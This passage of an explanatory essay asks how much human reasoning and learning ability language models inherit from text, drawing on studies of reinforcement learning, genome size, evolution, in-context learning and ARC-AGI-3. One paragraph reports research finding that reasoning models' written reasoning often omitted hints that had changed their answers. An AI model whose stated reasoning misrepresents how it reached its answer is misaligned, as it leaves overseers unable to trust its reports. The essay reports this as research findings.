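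This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. A model that adds thoughts to its own training text gains no new information about how people think, but it divides a difficult prediction into several easier ones, so it can learn from passages that would otherwise have been too hard to predict.

### Checking and backtracking

Good reasoners also notice mistakes. Suppose the model in the sixteen-step example catches half of its wrong steps, redoes each of those once and never rejects a correct one. Its success rate per step rises from 90 to 94.5 per cent, and its chance of getting the whole solution right rises from 19 to about 40 per cent. Finished writing teaches this habit poorly, because writers delete their wrong steps and leave no record of noticing them.

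Some models nevertheless have the habit before any reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with about 3 billion parameters each. They used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 6, 8 and 50 can reach 98 with 50 × 2 − (8 − 6). Qwen ended up solving about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent.

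The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already checked and backtracked before reinforcement learning, but Llama rarely did. After the researchers trained Llama on a few examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, while filler text of the same length did not help.

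Pretraining can supply these habits too. Gandhi and colleagues selected and rewrote mathematical web text so that it contained more behaviours such as checking and backtracking. After additional pretraining on this text, Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen. Such behaviours were uncommon in the original web text, even in mathematics.

Qwen may have picked up habits such as backtracking from the few people who show their working, or from mathematics written by earlier Qwen models, which its developers have said was part of its pretraining data. To find out how much comes from human writing, researchers would need two models whose training data differed only in this respect, but Qwen and Llama differ in many others.

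### Does reinforcement learning add steps?

Reasoning models write long sequences of steps before they answer. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes these steps as hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks, which are roughly what authors remove from a finished paper. Reinforcement learning makes the sequences longer and more successful. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new ways of reasoning or makes a model use the ones it had after pretraining more often.

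One way to investigate is to give a model many attempts at the same problem. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will usually fail on a single try, but has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2025) used this method to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues inferred that reinforcement learning had mostly selected solutions that the original model could already produce, and had made some others less likely.

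This comparison counts only final answers, and a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes be right by accident. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) also required the reasoning to be correct, as judged by another model. By that standard, reinforcement learning kept its advantage even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some kinds of problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so the study does not compare reinforcement learning with pretraining alone.

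Aayush Karan and Yilun Du (2025) found support for the other side without any further training. They drew answers from a pretrained model in a way that favoured whole solutions to which the model already gave a high probability. On several tests, this nearly matched the gains from reinforcement learning, so for those tests, at least, the necessary steps were available after pretraining.

The cleanest evidence comes from models whose training the researchers fully controlled. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for it, but added little when they were already easy or much too hard. The model could apply a skill in an unfamiliar setting only if it had had at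 least a little exposure to that setting in pretraining.

The two sides are partly arguing about words. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so in a trivial sense reinforcement learning can only select among sequences the model could already produce. But if a model would need a billion attempts to find a proof, it makes little sense to say that it could already produce one. It is more useful to ask how far training can extend a model's abilities from what it does occasionally to what it almost never does. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training can extend them somewhat, in small stages, from a starting point that pretraining has to provide.

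Reinforcement learning also selects steps crudely. Karpathy complained to Patel that it rewards everything a model did on the way to a correct answer, including its wrong turns. A person who solves a problem would look back and decide which parts worked. Some methods now deal with part of this problem. For example, *Think Less, Locally* finds places where a model already has enough information to answer but keeps reasoning. It generates shorter correct endings from those points and trains the model to prefer them.

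### Steps people took and steps that work

The methods reward different things, which affects how much their steps can reveal about people. STaR and most reinforcement learning favour steps that lead to correct answers. Quiet-STaR and the method of Ruan and Band favour thoughts that make the actual text more probable, even if the text is wrong. If a pupil's homework gives 75 for 47 + 38, a thought such as "forget the carry" helps predict that answer, while correct reasoning does not.

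Methods that predict the text therefore have a better chance of finding the steps people took, but the text is often not enough to identify them. If a pupil simply remembered that 47 + 38 is 85, a model that inserts "7 plus 8 is 15, carry the 1" has added a plausible and useful step that the pupil never took. When two sets of latent steps predict everything a person wrote equally well, the model's choice between them reflects its earlier training.

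A model's written steps may not be the ones that produced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did something like Maier's experiment with reasoning models by slipping hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent of the time. Training had rewarded the models mainly for good answers, so it did little to make their reasoning an accurate record of how they reached them.

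To inherit a human skill, a model needs only steps that work, even if it never pictures a curve under a microscope the way Thurston did. The steps a person actually took matter when the task is to understand that person, as when a tutor wants to know why a pupil keeps getting 75. They may also matter for originality. If mathematicians get their best ideas from pictures and analogies that they never publish, a model that fills the gaps in their proofs with routine algebra could learn to check such ideas but not to come up with them.

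Researchers could test how closely the recovered steps match human thinking by recording people as they think aloud and write an argument. They could then give a model only the finished text and compare the thoughts it infers with the recordings, using Ericsson and Simon's conditions to decide which parts of the recordings to trust. The comparison would still miss moments of instant recognition, such as when an expert looks at an equation and sees which substitution will simplify it. No sentence passes through her mind at that moment, so any sentence a model inserts there is a substitute for her thinking.

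## The ability to learn from little data

An expert who sees at a glance which substitution will simplify an equation once had to learn to do so. She could write a good algebra textbook, but she can't say how her brain changed while she was studying. The way people learn is therefore the strongest candidate for something that text doesn't pass on. It may also be the most valuable, since a learner who has it can pick up much of the rest. People seem to have much better *sample efficiency* than language models, meaning that they learn more from the same amount of data. For example, a child who has seen one giraffe can usually recognise the next.

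### What fits in a genome

The main reason to think that evolution supplies a way of learning, and not finished knowledge, is the size of the genome, whose 3 billion letters, at 2 bits each, hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits (750 megabytes). Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with the space needed to list the brain's connections. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would take

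10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter of it concerned the brain. *Lost in translation* uses a lower estimate of one bit per connection, which is still about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome could easily hold a list of them all.

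Zador concludes that the human genome has to store rules for wiring a brain. Such rules can be very short. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

The mismatch is one reason Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, thinks evolution gave people an algorithm for finding knowledge. Zador himself holds nearly the opposite view, that most of what animals do is innate because they have too little time to learn it. Spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents.

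So the size limit rules out a complete wiring diagram but doesn't show how the genome divides its space between instincts and learning. A learning procedure may need very little of that space. Karpathy's nanochat, for example, can train a small chatbot with less than a megabyte of code, though it relies on other software. The limit also differs between animals. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so Zador suspects that a small genome may be an advantage because it favours general rules that work in many parts of the brain.

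Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ready-made skill can fit into a small genome. They gave each neuron in a network a binary label, a bit like the chemical markers on real neurons. A second, much smaller network used the labels of two neurons to calculate the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and then rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits.

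| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct for an ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of thing | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections would get about 10 per cent right on either task. The rebuilt networks therefore started with most of the skill, but they then learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. A network built to recognise digits was also somewhat slower at learning to recognise clothes than one with random connections.

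Compression helped a simulated cheetah adapt to stronger gravity. Without it, the cheetah often learned to move by tumbling or sliding on its back, which worked badly when the researchers increased gravity by half. The compressed versions ran normally and adjusted sooner.

These results suggest that a small genome could hold plenty of ready-made skill, which weakens the argument that its size implies it encodes a learning procedure. However, encoding a brain would require about 600,000-fold compression, far more than these results achieved. The method also passes on what a network learned during its life, which biological evolution normally does not do.

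### Selection for fast learning

In Midler and Pan Vazquez's simulations, each network trained briefly, and the researchers selected the ones that performed best afterwards. Each offspring inherited the connections its parent had before training, with small random changes. Selection could therefore favour networks that learned well without passing on anything they had learned.

These networks started badly but learned fast. After 2,000 generations, they kept a pole balanced for about 5 time steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than an untrained network. In a second task, which involved learning facts such as that a canary can fly, they again showed no improvement over the generations until they were allowed to train for longer. A network with no evolutionary history then needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to master the facts, while one with 4,000 generations behind it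 needed 148. Shuvaev and colleagues' networks, by contrast, had started well but learned at the ordinary speed.

The journal eLife, which published Midler and Pan Vazquez's paper with its reviews, called the work useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison in which networks train a little, change at random and repeat the cycle without selection, to show how much selection contributed. The same reviewer found it implausible that offspring inherit a full set of connection strengths, which the human genome is too small to hold. The simulations also evolved and tested each network on a single task, whereas animals face many. The other reviewer thought Midler and Pan Vazquez had largely rediscovered a known method. This reviewer said the main idea was already apparent in a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, and that a long line of studies the paper doesn't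 cite had developed it further.

The simulations are still a good example of how a network can be ready to learn without its behaviour showing it. Similarly, a newborn's helplessness is poor evidence that she has inherited little.

### Attention or learning?

Experiments on animals give some idea of what selection changed. *Sinking In* (Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, 2020) argues that when evolution has made animals better at learning something in particular, it has mostly done so by changing peripheral processes rather than the central ones that draw inferences and store memories. Peripheral processes include perception, movement, attention and motivation.

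Rats may not need a special mechanism to learn which foods are poisonous, although psychologists inferred from a famous 1966 experiment that evolution had built one. John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water accompanied by lights and sounds, and then made them ill or gave them an electric shock. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour, and the rats that had been shocked avoided the lights and sounds. But in later experiments, rats did learn to avoid a flavour that came before a shock if the interval between the two was longer. They also learned to associate other signals with illness, which the earlier researchers had missed because they measured only drinking.

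The rats' reactions do differ. A rat that expects nausea makes faces of disgust, and a rat that expects pain freezes, whatever the warning signal was. Heyes and colleagues conclude that the learning is the same in both cases and that evolution has specialised the response. Snakes are a similar case. In *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes*, Sotala (2020) summarises their argument that people have an inborn tendency to notice snakes rather than a fear system that learns about snakes unusually fast.

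Experiments with fruit flies show selection acting on learning but don't show which ability changed. Researchers let flies discover that one of two fruits contained bitter quinine, then offered them both fruits without quinine and kept only the eggs laid on the fruit that had never contained it. After 45 generations, the flies learned faster to avoid fruits with quinine, including tomato and apple, which their ancestors had not encountered in the experiment. They may have become better at forming associations or better at tasting quinine.

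Heyes and colleagues admit that the rat studies can't prove that evolution left the central processes unchanged. Their evidence also concerns learning about particular things, such as poison. If human ancestors became better at learning in general, perhaps by holding more in mind at once, experiments on taste and snakes probably wouldn't reveal it.

If they are right, developers have to match one general learning procedure rather than many specialised ones. But attention and motivation also affect sample efficiency. A baby who looks at faces and listens to voices gets more useful data than one who stares at the ceiling. A model in pretraining can't choose its data, though it benefits from the choices people made about what was worth writing about.

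Culture may also supply part of the ability to learn. Heyes (2018), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, argues that cultural rather than genetic evolution shaped imitation, language and the understanding of other minds. If so, people get some of their learning ability from others, and text could record more of it than it records about neurons, because people write down study advice, worked examples and corrections to other people's mistakes.

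### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. By that estimate, a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, a figure Patel quoted to Karpathy. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is more than 100,000 times as many words as the child has heard. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its 2025 model Qwen3. The companies with the strongest models seldom publish their totals.

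The ratio is a poor measure of how much better children learn. Llama 3 also learned some organic chemistry, tax law and Portuguese from its text, and a 13-year-old who had heard only 100 million words would know little about any of these. The child has also had years of sights, sounds and experiments with toys, which a count of words leaves out. Most importantly, the child was born with a brain that evolution had prepared, while the model started from random parameters, so the ratio reflects this head start as well as the speed of learning.

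Grimmer argues that the success of neural networks doesn't settle the philosophical dispute over innate knowledge, because it doesn't show that human minds learn everything from experience. Engineers usually design networks to learn that way, by starting them from random parameters and giving them huge amounts of data. He proposes to test the alternative, that some knowledge is innate, by simulating evolution and learning together.

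Learning grammar doesn't require trillions of words. A neural network with no inborn grammar can learn a lot of it from about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports on the first round of a competition in which teams could train models on 100 million words or only 10 million, much of it transcribed speech. Many of the tests required models to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim". The winning design outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

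The winner was still a worse learner than a child, because it went through the same text hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In the second round, in 2024, the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to do better. They had also added a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, and many entries did little better than guessing on it. None of the small models could hold an everyday conversation like a 12-year-old. Teams that tried to imitate childhood more closely gained little. Many presented the text in order of difficulty, mostly without success, and in the second round no team that trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own models.

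Developers can give a network part of the head start that evolution gave humans. Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) trained a network on many artificial languages, adjusting its starting parameters so that it could learn each new one quickly. The network could then learn an unfamiliar artificial language from a few examples, which an ordinary network couldn't do. But this preparation helped only slightly when the network learned English.

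### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Sutskever thinks inherited knowledge only partly explains why people can learn from little data. He told Patel that evolution has probably given us a great deal for vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever believes that at five he himself could already recognise cars well enough for driving, even though a five-year-old spends most of his time at home and sees little variety. Inherited expertise might explain that, but it is a less plausible explanation for mathematics and programming, which our ancestors never needed. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he says, they "might have just better machine learning, period."

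Sutskever compares today's models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a second student who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. The models do well on difficult tests, but when asked to fix a bug in a program, they introduce a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, they bring back the first.

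The argument has a gap, because a new skill can draw on old abilities. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for algebra specifically, but people who learn it already have a sense of quantity and space and can track several objects at once. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that reading, which is also recent, takes over parts of the visual system that evolved to recognise objects. A programmer who follows a value through a program may use the same ability that lets people remember who borrowed what from whom.

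People have also adapted these subjects to suit human minds. Mathematicians replaced Roman numerals with a notation that makes long division manageable, and designers of programming languages try to make code easy to read. A student who learns quickly benefits from centuries of work by people with brains like hers.

People may not learn these skills quickly. A pupil who has 150 hours of mathematics a year for 11 years gets 1,650 hours in total, and many such pupils still find fractions hard. Sutskever's second student is unusual, as Sutskever acknowledges by crediting him with the "it" factor. Before his 100 hours of practice, the student had also spent about twenty years learning to read, reason and use a computer. A fair comparison would require giving a pretrained model the same 100 hours of exercises and seeing how well it did.

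There is also no sharp line between a better learning method and a better prior (the expectations a learner has before seeing the data). Zador mentions a theorem that no learner can do well on every possible problem, so a learner that does well in our world must expect the kinds of pattern our world contains. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and expects 10 is preferring a simple pattern, since a more complicated formula that fits those four numbers could give 42 next. The same preference works well in physics, mathematics and programming. A very general prior of this kind would look just like the better machine learning that Sutskever describes.

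His argument is therefore better evidence that people inherit a general ability than that they inherit none. Evolution would have produced a general learning method too, and a model would still need to acquire it. It might even be easy to copy once somebody understood it. Sutskever thinks people's example proves that such a method is possible, and he hints that he knows the principle but can't discuss it. He attributes part of human learning to a robust value function, like the one he associates with emotion, which lets a learner driver sense that she is driving badly without a teacher telling her. A possible obstacle, he says, is that neurons may do more computation than we think. In that case, people would learn from less data partly by using more computation, and not only by using a better method.

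### Learning within the prompt

Language models can also learn without any change to their parameters. Suppose a user writes that in an invented language "tavi" means two cups, "tavo" means one cup and "meli" means two stones, and then asks for the word for one stone. A model can answer "melo" by inferring a rule from the three examples in its prompt, the text it is given. Researchers call this in-context learning.

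Pretraining rewards the ability to learn from little data, so models could develop it without anyone having written about how brains learn. A model is penalized for prediction errors on every token, including tokens that depend on something much earlier in the same document. For example, a novel may introduce a character called Orla in its first chapter and mention in the second that she is allergic to bees. A model that can pick up such facts at once will predict the tenth chapter better than one that relies only on what most novels have in common. The training text contains a vast number of these small learning problems, each with its own names, facts and rules.

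Experiments with artificial data support this explanation. Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of labeled handwritten characters. The networks learned to use the labels in the prompt when characters tended to recur within a short stretch and when many characters were rare. Words in ordinary text follow both patterns. Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) trained networks on lists of paired inputs and outputs, where each list followed a different linear formula. Given a new list, a trained network predicted the next output about as accurately as the standard statistical method for the problem.

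Patel suggested to Karpathy that pretraining develops a form of learning, as evolution developed ours. Karpathy largely agreed, and added that the network may be running a small version of its own training procedure inside its layers. He recalled a paper in which researchers set a network's parameters by hand to do this. Nobody knows whether large language models work that way. He compared what a model has learned in training to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. A model will usually answer questions about a book better if the prompt includes the relevant chapter. Karpathy would remove much of a model's factual knowledge because he suspects that the model relies on memorised facts in situations unlike anything on the internet.

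Patel quantified the contrast. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text, while its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt, about 35 million times as much. But these figures measure storage, as LeCun's count of bytes did for the eye. Llama 3 has about 128,000 different tokens, so a token can't convey more than 17 bits. Nearly all of the 320 kilobytes must be calculated from that token and the ones before it, not new information.

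Some apparent learning from the prompt is only recognition of a familiar task. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) gave models examples of a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but assigned the labels at random. The models did almost as well as with correct labels, so the examples had mainly served to identify which familiar task to perform. Jerry Wei and colleagues later found that the largest models followed labels that contradicted what they had learned in training, while small models mostly ignored such labels.

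A stricter test uses a language that is almost absent from the training text. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in its prompt, could translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues investigated this kind of result and found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated examples and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. Even so, the model learned from little data, since the materials amount to a few hundred pages. An untrained model, with random parameters, could have done nothing with them.

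These experiments undermine the claim that text can't supply a way of learning. They don't show that a way of learning acquired from text is as good as ours, since a person who learns Kalamang from a book can keep improving for years.

### Unfamiliar games

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test learning more directly. It consists of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a test of whether AI systems can adapt to new interactive environments, and treats efficiency as part of intelligence. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50 per cent.

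ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September, at a cost of $26,000. Astra was connected to the games by software called a harness. For this score it used ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. EconoTimes (2026) still gave these two figures in late October. Astra's scores may no longer be the highest, because companies have released newer models since then. One is Claude Fable 5.2, which leads a general index of AI models according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

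The low scores of March were partly a memory problem, so they didn't prove that language models can't learn in unfamiliar surroundings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its previous reasoning and condense its record of the game when the record grew too long. With these settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Its parameters were unchanged, so it could already learn from its moves, but under the official harness it lost much of what it had worked out.

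The improvement can't show that the ability came from text. Astra was trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and OpenAI has not published enough about its training to separate their effects. Developers who know what a test looks like can also train a model on thousands of similar games, making the test games more familiar to it than intended. A person who has played video games has a similar advantage, though from far fewer games. The score depends only on what happens during the test, not on how much data the model was trained on beforehand, so a model can get a high score even if its sample efficiency over the whole of training is poor.

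The games are also short compared with most human learning. Patel remarked to Sutskever that people who join his company probably become useful within about six months. During that time a new researcher gets to know the code, her colleagues and the ideas that have already failed, and nobody has to write these down for her or grade her progress. A model in the same job could keep notes and reread them each morning, which is how Astra got through the games. But unless its developers trained it further, its parameters would be the same after six months, and it would depend on having written down the right things.

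## How much of evolution's work remains uninherited

If a model can't learn on the job as a new researcher does, its developers have to get that ability from somewhere. Some people infer that developers still face most of the search that evolution carried out. Their argument has five premises:

1. Most of evolution's computation took place before language existed.
2. Text records the products of that computation poorly.
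3. A model can't learn from text what text does not record.
4. Developers have to find whatever the model doesn't learn by a search that costs about as much as evolution's did.
5. Transformative AI needs the missing abilities.

If all five premises are true, transformative AI is a long way off, because nobody can afford a search on that scale. But if each premise independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33 per cent.

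### Before language

The first premise is the safest. Cotra assumes that nervous systems have performed about the same amount of computation every second for 600 million years. Nobody knows when language began, but if it began 300,000 years ago, roughly when our species appeared, then 99.95 per cent of that computation came before it. Human brains add little to the total. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If they lived for 32 years on average, and each brain performed 10^15 FLOP per second, they performed 10^35 FLOP altogether, a millionth of Cotra's total of 10^41.

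These figures count the firing of neurons, though, not what evolution found, and they depend heavily on which animals are included. Most of Cotra's total comes from worms, including many that were never our ancestors. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil argues that every ability relevant to general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, roughly since our ancestors split from those of gorillas. If 100,000 apes were alive at any given time during that period, each performing 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, they would have performed about 10^34 FLOP in total, a ten-millionth of Cotra's figure. The population is a guess, and the smaller total is only relevant to a developer who already has something like an ape's brain.

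### Two meanings of "record"

The experiments on colour, hidden reasoning and robot control are relevant to the second and third premises, which are hard to defend together. If "record" means "state", the second premise is plausible, since hardly any text states how a baker's hands move. But then the third is false, because models infer a lot that no text states.

If "record" means "carry any information about", the third premise is true almost by definition, except for a network whose design happens to suit the problem. But the second premise then holds only if text carries almost no information about what evolution produced. That is plausible for muscle commands but clearly false for grammar. The ability to learn from a few examples is somewhere in between, since models acquire a version of it in pretraining.

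A weaker claim that avoids the problem is that some abilities leave too little trace in text for any affordable training run to recover them. This is probably true, but it leaves open how many abilities are missing and what they would cost to obtain. There are also other records of what people do, such as the recordings of their hands at work.

### A lock with three missing digits

Suppose a thief wants to open a lock with a ten-digit code, and he has a note with seven of the digits filled in. If the lock gives no sign until the whole code is right, he needs at most 10^3 tries to find the other three digits instead of 10^10, so the note saves him 99.99999 per cent of the work. But if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, he can find each digit separately in at most ten tries. The note then reduces his work from 100 tries to 30, a saving of only 70 per cent.

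In both cases he is missing three digits out of ten. So even if we knew that text supplied 70 per cent of what evolution found, the remaining search might take 30 per cent of the original effort or a ten-millionth of it. We don't know the percentage either, because nobody has a full list of what evolution found. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. That may be a reasonable impression of what they can do, but we can't use it to work out how much search the other three quarters would take.

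Natural selection must mostly have worked in steps, like opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. If a new generation of 10^21 worms had hatched every day for 600 million years, there would have been only about 2 × 10^32 worms, enough to try every 32-digit code. An eye depends on far more than 32 choices, so evolution can't have found it by trying complete designs at random. Eyes improved in steps, since a patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal even without a lens, and a poor lens helps a little more.

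Some steps may still have required several lucky changes at once. Biology can't easily rule this out, because observers exist only on planets where the luck occurred. Our own history would look much the same whether intelligence evolves on most planets like ours or on one in a million. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that allowing for such luck could multiply the computation needed to rerun evolution by up to a million, to 10^47 FLOP. Erdil also gives a reason not to adjust for luck. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, the improbable steps are evenly spaced on average, which would put the last one about 300 million years ago, before everything Erdil considers relevant to general intelligence.

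Karpathy told Patel that the evolution of intelligence surprised him, because he would have expected animals to keep getting bigger muscles. He also said that ravens are very clever although their brains are quite different from ours, which is weak evidence that intelligence evolved more than once. Patel passed on an explanation from the writer Gwern Branwen and the researcher Carl Shulman. Birds may have much the same kind of learning algorithm as primates, but a bird with a much heavier brain couldn't fly. Our ancestors had hands, so a slightly better brain was useful to them at once. If that is right, the last few steps toward human intelligence were not hard to find, but few animals could benefit from them. But ravens and people have a common ancestor that already had a brain, so ravens aren't evidence of how hard the earlier steps were.

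Text can also supply enough of what an ability requires for trial and error to start producing useful feedback. Karpathy's early web agents almost never earned a reward, but an agent built on a language model succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. Text can therefore make an ability much easier to find even when it contains no examples of that ability.

### If the cost were proportional

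The fourth premise is most damaging if the remaining cost is proportional to what is missing. Suppose that text supplied 99.9 per cent of evolution's work and saved exactly 99.9 per cent of the computation. The rest would still require

0.001 × 10^41 = 10^38 FLOP.

In September 2025 the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the remainder would be 200 billion times larger. Newer runs have probably used more, but even a run a hundred times larger would be too small by a factor of 2 billion. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could cover the remainder only if text supplied all but five parts in 10^15 of evolution's work.

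The fraction of evolution's work left out of text doesn't settle how far away transformative AI is. If the effort needed to make up that fraction is proportional to its size, it makes no practical difference whether text passes on half of evolution's work or 99.9 per cent of it. If the effort isn't proportional, we can't infer how much remains from the percentage.

Cotra did not assume that the compute required scales proportionally. Her other five hypotheses estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model without repeating evolution's search. Several depend on the horizon, which is roughly how long a model has to act before its developers can tell whether it did well. The horizon is about a second for predicting a word and might be years for learning a profession.

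| Hypothesis | What training would involve | Median estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About a thousand times what one brain performs by the age of 32 | 10^27 |
| Short horizon | A large neural network, with results after about half a minute | 10^31 |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with results after about five years | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | A large neural network, with results after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 |
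| Long horizon | A large neural network, with results after about a year | 10^38 |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have performed | 10^41 |

The long-horizon estimate happens to equal the 10^38 FLOP left over in the proportional calculation, so a pessimist can reach that number without assuming proportionality. A network running at 10^16 FLOP per second would need that much computation for 3 × 10^14 trials, about one per parameter, if each trial lasted a year of the model's own time. Cotra thought such training might be necessary if transformative AI needs an ability like learning from little data, which evolution could test only over an animal's life. She estimated a chance of about 80 per cent that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020.

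Her estimate falls steeply if a model can learn most of a long task from short ones. In one of her illustrations, training examples range from one second to 32 years in tenfold steps. If four fifths of the examples can be one second long, four fifths of the remainder ten seconds long, and so on, the average length is 15 minutes. If the fraction at each step is only one fifth, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation. Predicting text provides a vast number of very short examples. The amount of training a model still needs may therefore depend less on what text omits than on how well skills learned from short examples carry over to long tasks.

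### What existing systems show about cost

Computers that recognise objects are good evidence against the fourth premise. If only a millionth of evolution's computation went into this ability, that would still be 10^35 FLOP, or 200 million times the largest published estimate for any training run. The first programs to recognise objects well used far less computation than today's largest models. The premise is therefore false for this ability, even allowing for very large errors in these estimates.

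But this success is weaker evidence about how much work searching takes, because people had labelled the training photographs and the programs copied their judgements. Language models likewise copy what people have written, so their fluency shows that copying takes little work where good records exist. AlphaStar, a game-playing system that Cotra used to argue that engineers can outdo evolution, also began by imitating people's games.

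A better test is an ability that a machine finds by trial and error. The simulated cheetah learned to run without recordings of cheetahs to copy, and with far less computation than evolution used. But its designers gave it legs, which evolution also had to find. Programs have also taught themselves chess and Go by playing against themselves, but people invented these games, so we can't use them to estimate how much computation it takes to find something that evolution had to find.

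These successes are very weak evidence of how hard it will be for machines to acquire the abilities they still lack. Machines tend to acquire the easiest abilities first, so the ones they have are a biased sample.

In 2020, Cotra noted that no model could learn a complex game in a few minutes, as people do. She estimated that training one to do so would cost about $200 million if it needed a network at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain. If the genome hypothesis were right, it would have cost only about $2 million, so she took the absence of such models as evidence against that hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra can now learn short puzzle games from its own moves. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation Astra took, but it must have been far less than 10^38 FLOP. Some ability to learn quickly therefore takes much less computation than that. We don't yet know whether the same is true of learning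 a job over six months, because the games don't test that.

### Lessons that died with the learner

Pope argues that evolution needed so much computation because nearly everything an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies, and only the genes it passed on remain. By his estimate, a brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most of the 10^41 FLOP therefore went into learning things that other animals had to learn again.

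Developers, by contrast, usually put most of their computation into one long training run, in which the model keeps what it learns. Researchers have also tried methods that, like evolution, put a learner inside a larger search. Pope cites one that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learner as on the outer search. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner part. If waste of this kind accounts for most of the computation evolution used, a developer looking for a missing ability has no reason to repeat that computation.

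Culture also let people avoid some of the waste by passing on part of what each generation learned. Pope calculates that if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how one adjustment in a brain compares with one generation of selection. But people's brains have apparently changed little in 60,000 years, as Patel said when summarising Pope's argument to Karpathy, and farming is only about 10,000 years old. Much of the difference between a band of hunters and a country with power stations comes from what people have taught one another, and a great deal of that is in books.

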